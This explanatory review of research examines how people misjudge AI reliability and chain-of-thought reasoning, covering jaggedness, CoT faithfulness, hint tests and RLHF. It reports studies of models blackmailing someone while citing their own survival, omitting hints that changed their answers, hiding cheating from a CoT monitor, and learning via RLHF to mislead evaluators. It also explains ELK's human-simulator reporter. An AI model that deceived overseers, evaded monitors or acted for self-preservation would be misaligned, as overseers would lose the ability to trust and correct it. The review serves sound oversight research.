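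The researchers drew 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. People estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. This produced 18,972 examples. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that seemed likely to change it.

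BERT, a small language model trained on these examples, could predict fairly well when people would change their minds. Its predictions suggest that a wrong answer changes beliefs more often than a right one. For instance, a correct answer to a basic question about colour should barely change what people expect on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer should make them doubt the model that gave it. This fits the Ability Model. However, participants were not asked to make the same predictions about humans, so the study does not show that they were projecting.

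Vafa and colleagues use a simple example to show how these beliefs can make a better model worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who tries the first model correctly concludes that it can do only arithmetic, uses it only for that, and gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems assumes it can do all mathematics. If this user asks about all three subjects equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong.

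The researchers then compared eight models on how well their answers matched the beliefs BERT predicted. GPT-4 came first for a user who would rely on any answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right. It came last for a cautious user who required 99% confidence, because the score for that user heavily penalizes trust in wrong answers. A capable model gets more of the checked questions right, which probably raises people's confidence in its other answers, including the wrong ones.

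The differences at the 99% level were small, with scores of 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model. They are also based on BERT's predictions for only 500 pairs of questions. They show that a more capable model can do worse in use, but they are weak evidence that this happens often.

How far one impression spreads also depends on what people are judging. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. If someone finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI's accuracy, they started the next with 3 to 4 points more, even though its accuracy differed between tasks. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that students using a general-purpose AI agent set their trust for each task rather than for the agent as a whole. They seemed to withdraw that trust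 when an action was irreversible and visible to others. The two findings are compatible because an overall impression can partly carry over even if people still consider some actions too risky to delegate.

### How far current models still differ from people

The models in these experiments are out of date, and ChatGPT's failures on school mathematics in 2023 are little evidence of what AI can do now. But current models are still uneven by human standards. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) use "jaggedness" to describe how models perform at expert level on many challenging tasks but fail others that most people find simple.

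*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions, with tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times in a row. The top five averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

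A question's difficulty for people was a poor guide to its difficulty for the models. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76% correct, compared with 98% for the models) and best on questions about images (84%, compared with 83%). Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but the models almost always got it right. Object counting was among the easiest for people and the hardest for the models.

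Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the negative correlation may not hold for everyday questions. They also measured human accuracy on a larger set of questions than they used for the models. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, and the five models that helped select the questions showed the same order of categories on the larger set.

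A mistake was also weak evidence about nearly identical questions. When one of the top 12 models made any mistake in a group of four questions, it usually answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Different models often failed on the same question, though. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few mistakes. So the failures have some pattern, but people could not have predicted it from what they find difficult themselves.

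Better models may not solve this problem. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic theory of AI adoption, treats an AI model as accurate near scattered points of knowledge and less accurate in the gaps between them. Larger models have more of these points, which raises average quality but still leaves some gaps. Users need to know how reliable the model is on their own question, but they usually see only signs of its overall quality.

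### Too much trust and too little

An overseer reading a chain of thought could make both kinds of mistake. Suppose a model proves a difficult result using a clever substitution, then counts the remaining cases in a diagram. The overseer spends an hour confirming that the substitution works. If a colleague had written the proof, the overseer could reasonably skim the count, because anyone who could find the substitution could surely count. But a model may be more likely to get the count wrong than the substitution. About three quarters of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test came from misreading images.

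The risk is smaller when the task is entirely in text, where the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure. But in 8% of wrong answers across all the models, the model solved the familiar version of a problem or accepted a false premise. For example, a model might give the standard solution to a well-known riddle after someone changed the key detail. An overseer who recognizes the riddle and its standard solution could easily approve the answer.

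Suppose a model makes a correct substitution in a proof but miscounts the letters in a word along the way. An overseer who would think a colleague careless or confused for making that mistake may reject the whole proof. The proof does fail if its conclusion depends on the letter count. Otherwise, the miscount is weak evidence against the substitution, and the overseer has rejected a sound argument.

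No one in these experiments was overseeing a model's reasoning. In the spot check on mathematics problems, participants saw ChatGPT's output and whether its answer was right, then predicted its result on another problem. The parents judged Dewey by its replies. Checking a model's steps could help an overseer notice that it had misread a diagram, but it could also make an impressive argument more persuasive.

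The same person can also make both mistakes in turn. Dreyfuss and Raux extended their theory to an AI that improves over time, and found that people who project human difficulty onto it start using it later than they should. Once they start, they use it for everything, including tasks that humans still do better.

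## Whether readers can tell how a chain of thought produced its answer

An overseer who checks a model's steps needs to know which ones the answer depends on. A chain of thought can run to hundreds of sentences, and a mistake in one the model never used doesn't affect the answer. Many researchers assume they can tell which steps the model used by reading the text. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset, 244 also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

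### Asking people which sentence mattered

Levy and colleagues tested whether people can do this. They first had to find out which sentences mattered. They picked one sentence in a chain of thought as the target, deleted a single earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again from what remained. If the new sentence meant something different, they concluded that the target depended on the deleted one:

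target depends on sentence *c* ⇔ model(problem, all earlier sentences) ≉ model(problem, all earlier sentences except *c*)

The sign ≉ means "does not have the same meaning as". The model always chose its most probable next word, so random variation could not cause a difference. Another language model rated how alike the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale, and the researchers kept only the clear cases, rated 2 or lower or 8 or higher. They checked a sample of 200 sentences by hand and found no errors.

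The chains came from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had both correctly solved the same 15 school mathematics problems. Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions. Each question showed a problem, the model's reasoning up to a target sentence, and four earlier sentences to choose from. The target depended on exactly one of the four. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin without that sentence. The top half of scorers earned a bonus.

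Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Scientific background, education, experience with AI, and time spent on a question (typically about 44 seconds) made no clear difference.

Pooling the participants' answers helped a little. The most popular option was right on 20 of the 50 questions (40%), compared with the 12 or 13 expected from guessing. But wide agreement did not indicate that an answer was right. On 25 questions at least half of the participants chose the same option, and that option was right on only 40% of those questions according to the paper's text, or 42% according to its abstract.

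Participants did better on R1's chains (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%). The Qwen3 figure is below chance, but only by about one question. The averages imply that about 26 questions used Qwen3's chains, and people got about 5.4 of them right, while guessing would have given 6.5. This difference is too small to prove that people were systematically misled. The statistical test allowed for differences between participants but not between questions, so another set of 50 questions might have given quite different figures for the two models.

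### What deleting a sentence measures

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how far he runs in a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although another option restates the problem, including the length of each sprint, and looks like the obvious source. When the researchers deleted the "Hmm" sentence, the model began the next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

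Removing the restatement makes no difference because the problem itself also gives the 60 metres. The remark about breaking the problem down contains no facts, but it introduces a list of them, and without it the model wrote a plan instead. So a participant who chose the restatement was wrong about what made the model write that sentence at that point, but not unreasonable about where its content came from. The test also doesn't show that the remark affected the answer, because the researchers regenerated only one sentence. A model that solves such problems reliably would probably have reached 540 metres with or without it.

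In another question, R1 worked out that 16 glasses cost $64, then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this sentence depended on an earlier calculation of the discounted price, but it depended on the chain's opening words, "Okay, let's see". When the researchers deleted those words, R1 stated the total without stopping to check. It is hard to call this a logical dependence. The model may have been almost equally likely to check or to conclude, so a change of a few words could have determined which it did.

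A careful reader did, however, have a fair chance of correctly answering a question about sheep. In it, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many, and the target multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, but the chain repeated that fact just before the target, so deleting its first appearance changed nothing. The right answer was the sentence that gives Seattle's 20 sheep.

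Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Branches* that a model often writes a deleted idea again later. They therefore let the model continue from many points in a chain, and kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the text. They also found that inserting handwritten sentences into a chain had little effect on the model's decision, while inserting similar sentences that the model itself might have written there had much larger effects. A chain with a sentence cut out may likewise be text the model would never have produced, so the model's reaction to it could be a poor guide to how the model normally works.

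Macar and colleagues found a large gap between what a chain of thought seems to show and what drives the result. They studied a test scenario in which models blackmail someone by threatening to expose an affair. The models' chains included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements were easy to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out the plan had a larger effect. The researchers suggest that the statements about survival mostly served to justify a decision after the fact. A reader would naturally take survival as the models' motive, because it would be a person's motive.

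Levy and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that people cannot predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the reasoning. The study included no solutions written by people, and participants might have done just as badly at predicting how a person's next sentence would change if an earlier one were deleted. If so, the low score reflects the unusual task more than anything specific to AI.

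The study also did not test projection. Participants did not say which sentence they would have relied on themselves, so we can't check whether their mistakes followed their own habits. Self-projection should make people disagree when they would solve a problem differently, yet most participants agreed on half of the questions. This could still be self-projection if nearly everyone would solve James's problem the same way, or anthropomorphic projection if participants shared a view of how people in general reason. Participants may also just have looked for the sentence whose content was closest to the target. In the sprint question, they could find the restatement this way without thinking about how the model, or anyone else, would solve the problem.

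### Restarting the model at every step

Du and colleagues judge a step by its effect on the final answer instead of on the next sentence. By restarting the model many times from each point in a chain, they estimate its chance of ending with the answer it originally gave. The change in that chance is the step's "advantage", a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = chance of reaching that answer after the step − chance before the step

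The two similar self-checks in the earlier geometry problem show why this is useful. One was about the possibility of "an error in the problem setup" and made no difference. The other was about a possible mistake in "the coordinate assignment for point A". It led to the discovery of a wrong sign and had an advantage of 0.42 (about 94% − 52%). Both sentences look like someone double-checking, so an overseer would have little reason to think that only one of them mattered.

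The researchers applied this method to small Qwen3 models solving 180 mathematics problems, with 50 restarts at each step. Fifty restarts give only a rough estimate (when the true chance is one half, the standard error is about 7 percentage points), so they looked for lasting shifts along the chain as well as jumps at single steps. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in the smallest model's chains were consequential.

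A step can be necessary and still have no advantage. Suppose a model writes that three sprints of 60 metres make 180 metres. The total of 540 follows from this, but if the model would have reached 540 from any point in the chain, the step does not change its chances. A step can have an advantage only if the outcome was still uncertain when the model wrote it. Easy problems therefore have few steps that matter by this measure. The problems Levy and colleagues used were easy, so perhaps no sentence in James's chain had an advantage.

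Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the consequential steps from the text alone. Some models were judges, which received instructions but no special training, and others were critics, trained on thousands of measured steps. The researchers compared both with a ceiling, the score that perfect knowledge would get given the noise in the measurements. The best judge did better than chance, but its score on a standard measure of ranking consequential steps above the rest was only about a ninth of the ceiling.

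The critics did much better, mostly on chains that ended in a wrong answer. The table shows what share of the steps they were most confident about (the top 0.5%) were consequential, on new problems from the same tests they trained on.

| | Chains with a wrong answer | Chains with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | about 2% | about 2% |
| Trained critics | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Ceiling | about 61% | 72% |

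The critics may have scored high on wrong answers partly because the consequential step in those chains was often the one that stated the final answer. A critic can learn to flag that step without understanding the mathematics. The pattern also suggests that the model sometimes produced a wrong answer at the end without building up to it. In chains with a right answer, the consequential step is more likely to be the insight that solved the problem, and the critics rarely found it. A critic with 27 billion parameters was hardly better than one with 1.7 billion, which suggests that the text contains little of the information the critics lacked, at least for small models doing mathematics.

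### Text that helps a model without describing its work

A chain of thought can improve a model's answer without describing how the model found it, though it seems natural to infer one from the other. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains this by imagining a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard, but whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add only one word each time. The notes have to contain enough for the person to continue, but they don't have to describe how the person did the work. The person might do several sums in their head and write down only the result, or use a private shorthand.

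They also give an example from mathematics. A program writes out the Catalan numbers, which appear in many counting problems: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It gets each one by multiplying earlier numbers in pairs and adding the products, so that

42 = 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1

The program needs the earlier numbers to continue, but the list does not show the rule the program uses. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program would work just as well, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them.

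In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe training models to find paths through mazes by imitating the written record of a standard search algorithm. They trained other models on swapped records, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. These models found paths about as well. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern in the text helped the models more than its meaning did.

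The length of the text was also misleading. One model trained on complicated mazes often produced extremely long reasoning traces when there were no walls around the start and goal, and still failed to connect them. The length of these traces had little to do with how hard the problem was, whereas a person who wrote pages about such a problem would be struggling with something.

These models had learned only from search records, so the findings may not apply to large language models, which start with human writing and would be expected to use words in their usual senses. Kambhampati and colleagues report a related result with large language models, however. They trained Llama and Qwen models on wrong reasoning paired with right answers, and these models answered questions even better than models trained on correct reasoning. So a language model can also learn to benefit from text whose meaning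 is wrong. But the researchers deliberately trained these models on wrong text, so the result doesn't show how a model uses its chain of thought without such training.

Kambhampati and colleagues also suspect that people trust these texts because they read parts of a long chain, find phrases that a person solving the problem might use, and assume that the rest is sound. They do not test this conjecture, which resembles Yang and colleagues' theory that people judge an explanation by how similar it is to their own.

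Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate texts that accompanied a model's answers to questions about dates and events. Each person saw one of four kinds of text: R1's own chain of thought, a summary of that chain written by GPT-4o-mini, an explanation of it also written by GPT-4o-mini, or the output of an algorithm that picked the relevant facts out of the source passage.

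| Statement (agreement from 1 to 5) | R1's chain | Summary | Explanation | Algorithm's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps in the reasoning | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |

R1's chain also scored lowest on whether the text helped people understand why the model reached its conclusion, although it was the only one of the four that a model had written while working out its answer. The algorithm's text, which did not come from a model's reasoning, scored highest, at 4.86. The study calls some of these ratings "faithfulness", but participants could judge only whether a text was complete and agreed with the passage, so they were rating plausibility as Jacovi and Goldberg define it.

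The researchers trained four smaller models on each kind of text, and R1's chains produced the most accurate answers in three of them. This supports the view that what helps a model differs from what satisfies a reader. It does not show that R1's chains misdescribed its reasoning, because a rambling account of messy work might be accurate even if people find it tiresome to read.

### Deliberation after the answer is settled

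In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model keeps deliberating in writing after its answer is settled. They used three methods to try to predict the final answer at each point in the chain of thought. They trained a probe, a small program, to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. They also cut the chain short and made the model answer immediately. Lastly, they had another language model read the text so far and report whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

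On questions that mainly required recall, the probe could predict R1's final answer long before the reader could. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved together. The researchers compared how quickly each became more accurate, with zero meaning the same rate. For R1, the result was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, at 0.435 and 0.227.

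In one example, R1 was asked what the phrase "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the answer with over 90% confidence from the start, and its confidence never changed while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. People usually assume that someone who is still weighing the options has not made up their mind. An overseer who read this chain that way would think that the question was difficult for the model and that the discussion had determined its answer.

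The information a probe uses to guess the answer might not yet control the model's output, so the guess does not prove that the model has finished working out the answer. But when Boppana and colleagues ended R1's reasoning on the recall questions as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they cut 68% of the text and kept 97% of the accuracy. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found the same pattern in several families of reasoning models. The models often settled on an answer within a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps left the answer's probability unchanged.

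Du and colleagues come to a similar view from their restarts, but their evidence is weaker. In 61% of its responses with reasoning mode on, their smallest model was more likely than not to end with the right answer from the first step onward, compared with 24% with the mode off. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But each restart let the model go on reasoning, so a high chance of success at the start could also mean that its later reasoning was reliable. For example, someone who knows how to add will almost certainly get 36 + 59 right, but still has to work it out.

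The evidence on expressions such as "wait" and "aha" is mixed. Kambhampati and colleagues think it unjustified to treat an "aha" as a sudden realization, because it changes nothing inside the model except to make its input one word longer. Boppana and colleagues found that, in R1's responses to the recall questions, such turns in the text occurred in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and in 4.5% otherwise. So an overseer who sees R1 reconsider has some reason to think that the answer was in doubt. But the turns did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence, so they are a poor guide to when the model changed course. The difference is also smaller than the paper's abstract suggests in stating that such turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

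### When a model needs the text

The best reply to the sceptics is that most of their examples come from tasks the model could do without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues point out that when a task is difficult enough, the reasoning has to pass through the text. People can by default understand what is written there, they add, though other relevant reasoning may take place outside it. But an overseer looking for misbehaviour needs to understand only enough of the reasoning to notice that something is wrong.

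METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for the models to solve unaided, along with a clue to the answer, so a model that answered correctly must have used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation that the model could do only in writing.

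When the model needed to write to use the clue, it nearly always left clear evidence. In 21,272 such runs, the researchers found only three in which the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown how it worked the clue out. METR counts a chain as informative even if it misstates where an idea came from. In an invented example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and later writes that it wonders what 16 plus 7 is. The claim about the dream is false, but a reader can still see the calculation that led to 23.

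A language model that read the chains without seeing the clues correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used one, but wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. If clue use were rare, say 10 runs in 1,000, this reader would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 38 others, so only about a fifth of its flags would be correct. The researchers had also written prompts that pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* later tested newer models and found that hidden use of clues was again mostly confined to simple clues, although its extent varied widely between models.

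Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting something is different from misdescribing it. A short text has to omit much of what happens inside a model, and many chains of thought that fail one faithfulness test for omitting a clue still pass others.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that it is unwise to rely on chains of thought for safety monitoring until there is more than circumstantial evidence that they correspond to the model's computation. METR's results provide some of that evidence, since a model that cannot use a clue without writing must be making some use of what it writes. But they support a narrower kind of reading than overseers often attempt. METR's reader looked for one known behaviour, and any trace of it in the chain was enough. Participants in Levy and colleagues' study had to say which sentence led to which, and a chain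 full of relevant content may not show this. Haiku could add 36 and 59 without writing anything, so its reply does not support its claim that it carried the 1.

### How much of the failure is the reader's

A reader can fail because the text lacks the necessary information or because they don't know how to use what is there. Changing the text while keeping the same reader helps separate these causes. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from an AI monitor that read its chain of thought. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding chains of thought that revealed more about the output that followed. The same monitor then caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, and its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer chains alone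 did not explain the improvement. Much of the original failure therefore came from the text, at least for this model, which had learned to conceal its cheating.

The other way is to keep the text the same and change the reader, as Du and colleagues did when they trained their critics. The trained critics did better than untrained AI judges, which shows that the untrained judges had missed information that was in the text. The information that the trained critics still couldn't find, particularly in chains with right answers, may not be in the text at all.

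Nobody seems to have made either comparison with human readers. Levy and colleagues did not give their questions to an AI judge, and Du and colleagues did not ask people to find consequential steps. People might improve with training, as the critics did. Participants in Levy and colleagues' test got faster as they went but not clearly more accurate, though answering 50 questions is very different from learning from thousands of measured steps.

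The failure of AI judges also weakens the case that projection explains why people fail. If a reader with no schooling or working habits of its own cannot tell which self-check mattered, a person could fail without projecting anything. The comparison is imperfect because AI judges learned from human writing and may have picked up human expectations about what a step such as "let me check again" does. To test whether projection adds to the error, researchers would have to record which step each participant would have relied on, then check whether that person's wrong answers pick that step more often than other people's do.

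## How plausible explanations win approval and shape training

When an overseer misjudges a model's reasoning, the only harm may be one mistaken approval. But developers also train models on people's judgments, so a preference for a certain kind of explanation can change what a model writes for all its users.

### From a rating to a reward

Developers usually train models on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those picks, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score the reward model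 gives it. Developers want correct answers, but they collect people's judgments and train the model on the reward model's scores.

Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(score of A − score of B)])

In a hypothetical example, a rater's score for an explanation is its quality plus 2 times its resemblance to the rater's own reasoning, where resemblance ranges from 0 to 1. The probability that the rater picks one explanation over another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores, so equal scores give 50%. Two explanations of how a model added 36 + 59 both arrive at 95 and are equal in quality. One describes carrying the 1, which is unfaithful but has a resemblance of 0.9. The other faithfully describes the model's two parallel paths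 and has a resemblance of 0.3. The scores differ by 2 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 1.2, so the rater picks the unfaithful explanation about 77% of the time. For the rater to pick each equally often, the faithful explanation's quality would have to be 1.2 higher, an advantage that would win it about 77% of comparisons if resemblance didn't count.

The reward model is trained only on the picks. It can learn that explanations like the first score about 1.2 higher, but not how much of that difference comes from quality rather than familiarity.

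Training then enlarges the preference. A common method rewards high scores but penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, and β sets the strength of that penalty. In theory, the best policy under this method multiplies the starting odds of the unfaithful explanation over the other by exp(1.2/β). If the model began by writing each explanation half the time, it would end up writing the unfaithful one 92% of the time with β at 0.5, and 99.8% of the time with β at 0.2. Real training only approximates this, but it can turn a modest preference among raters into a nearly constant one in the model's output.

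Training on many people's ratings mostly passes on the habits they share, so it should affect self-projection and anthropomorphic projection differently. If half the raters carry the 1 and half use another method that the second explanation resembles equally well, their preferences cancel and the pooled data favor neither explanation. If four fifths carry the 1, about 66% of the pooled preferences favor the explanation that does the same.

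Individual errors cancel out only if raters err in different directions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings were about harm, not explanations, but the result is a reason not to assume that individual errors cancel out.

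Raters also respond to features other than familiar reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes longer answers that look more helpful and wrong answers that raters prefer because they are fluent. A fluent explanation that uses the method taught in school is also familiar, so ordinary preference data can't show which feature led raters to prefer it.

Developers of reasoning models mostly don't score the chain of thought, so ratings most directly affect the final answer and any explanation in it.

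### Explanations that leave out what changed the answer

This matters mainly because models' explanations are not always faithful. Researchers test faithfulness by asking a model a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 biased prompts with cues such as an answer attributed to an expert or a pattern in the positions of correct answers. Models followed these cues and gave reasoning that never mentioned them. Later reasoning models write at much greater length but still often omit the hints they follow. By Young's account, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training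 led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. With text-based hints, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the variation.

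The rate depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging the hint. In the strict method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The looser method accepted any reasoning chain containing telltale words, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and sent only the rest to a panel of AI judges.

| Hint | Acknowledged, strict method | Acknowledged, looser method |
|---|---|---|
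| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row is the most useful one for an overseer. Nearly every affected chain passed the looser test, but the stricter judge found that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A chain can mention the professor in passing and then give a seemingly independent argument for the same answer. A reader who would have solved the problem the same way has little reason to suspect that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

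Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with the earlier 39%, but the newer hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition, and the provider may have updated the model. The gap is therefore not evidence that models have become more candid.

A model may also leave out of its answer what it disclosed in its chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of chains and in none of its answers. *Lie to Me* calls this systematic suppression, but the count doesn't establish that, because a model picking one of four options may simply write a short answer. Still, ordinary raters see the answers, which mention the hint less often. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a related analysis of cases where models followed misleading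 hints, found that 11.8% acknowledged the hint in neither the chain of thought nor the answer.

The most recent of these measurements uses cues closer to everyday work. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with cues about the user's leanings. The cue came either in the user's message or through a tool, as when an agent looks up someone's emails. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

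For answers that matched the user's leaning, the researchers then measured how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this less often when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. The difference was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

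Some of those answers may have matched the user's side by coincidence. Each question had only two predefined sides, and between 43% and 58% of the answers in each condition, pooled across models, took the user's. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the same model took no firm position without the cue, but a model might still have reached the user's side for other reasons and had nothing to disclose. The comparison between the user's message and the tool is more reliable because the cue was worded identically in both.

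Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out a hint is not the same as misdescribing the reasoning, but they also show that a hint can alter a chain of thought that never mentions it. In one of their examples, the model reached the hinted answer by reinterpreting an "electrical path" as a physical path that nothing must block. Readers who don't know about the hint see only a strained interpretation, and they will probably attribute it to a misunderstanding, as they would if a person had written it.

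Hint tests show that models can write ordinary-looking reasoning while omitting something that changed their answer. These tests involve no human readers, so they do not measure how convincing people find such reasoning.

### Approval without accuracy

Seeing an AI's reasoning can make people more likely to agree with it even when they have good reason to hesitate. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew something relevant that the AI did not, and the researchers told them so. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Brief reasoning produced nearly all of this small increase, so the presence of reasoning seems to have mattered more than how much there was to check.

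Wen and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model on approval. They compared two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. For question answering, they used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and one on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how their evaluators checked code.

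The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students experienced in Python. They had 3 minutes to judge each answer about a passage and 10 minutes to judge each program. They did not know which version of the model had produced each output, and they earned more for correct judgments. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they judged correct.

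| Training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, evaluations of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The evaluators did not record how they would have solved the problems, so it is unclear whether projection caused the rise in false positives. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

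### Reporting what a person would believe

A model that learns to satisfy raters could learn to predict what they believe as well as to write persuasively. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this worry with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI can predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seemed to be there. To predict the camera's image correctly in those cases, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the thief tampered with it.

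The developers want to know whether the diamond is really there, so they train a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions. They can supply correct answers only for simple cases that people fully understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would answer all of those correctly. A direct translator puts what the AI has worked out into terms people understand. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and reports that. After a theft that people can't detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

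The two reporters give the same answers in training, and so score the same, unless the people who supply the answers make mistakes. If they are wrong about 1 case in 20, the honest translator scores 95% and the simulator scores 100% because it copies their mistakes, so training wrongly favours the simulator.

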